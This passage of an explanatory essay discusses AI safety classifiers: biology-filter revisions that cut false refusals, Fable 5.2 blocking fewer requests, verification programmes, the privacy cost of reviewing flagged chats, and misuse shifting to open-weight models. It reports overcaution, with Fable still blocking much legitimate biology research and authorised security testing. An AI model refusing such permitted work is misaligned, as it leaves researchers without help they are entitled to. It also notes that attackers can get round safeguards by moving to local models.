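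Biology is hard to filter because the same work can serve helpful or harmful purposes. Developing a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the germ it protects against. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier follows, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and ordinary study, while virology and toxicology remain restricted.

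Pogorelec reports another reduction in November, when Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. The number of blocks can't confirm that, but the claim is plausible. When nearly all alarms are false, as in the example of a million requests, a filter can eliminate more than half of them without missing any more harmful requests.

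Fable still blocks most biology research and much security testing, including authorised attempts to break into a client's system. The verification programmes are meant for people who do this work, but a university or a security company can show what it does more easily than a student or an independent researcher. Some people with good reasons to ask will therefore probably remain without access.

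Reviewing accounts also reduces customers' privacy. A company has to keep conversations for some time to find patterns across them, and someone may read those that a filter flags. In the example, employees who checked every alarm from the first filter would read messages from up to 5,000 innocent people to find 95 harmful requests. With the second automatic check, they would read messages from about 50 innocent people. More accurate filters therefore protect privacy as well as reducing false refusals, although software still scans everyone's messages.

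A user who objects to a company's safeguards, or whom the company has banned, can run an open-weight model at home. Some misuse will move to these models. A surveillance platform in Mali, for example, already ran on a local model. Stricter safeguards could also push honest researchers towards open-weight models, where nobody can notice if one of the researchers turns out to be dishonest.

Attackers who switch to another model can still get worse results, since a weaker model may accept a harmful task and then fail at it, as the small Llama model did in Kothamasu's tests. How much worse the results are depends on the task and on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. For a phishing email, the difference is probably close to zero.
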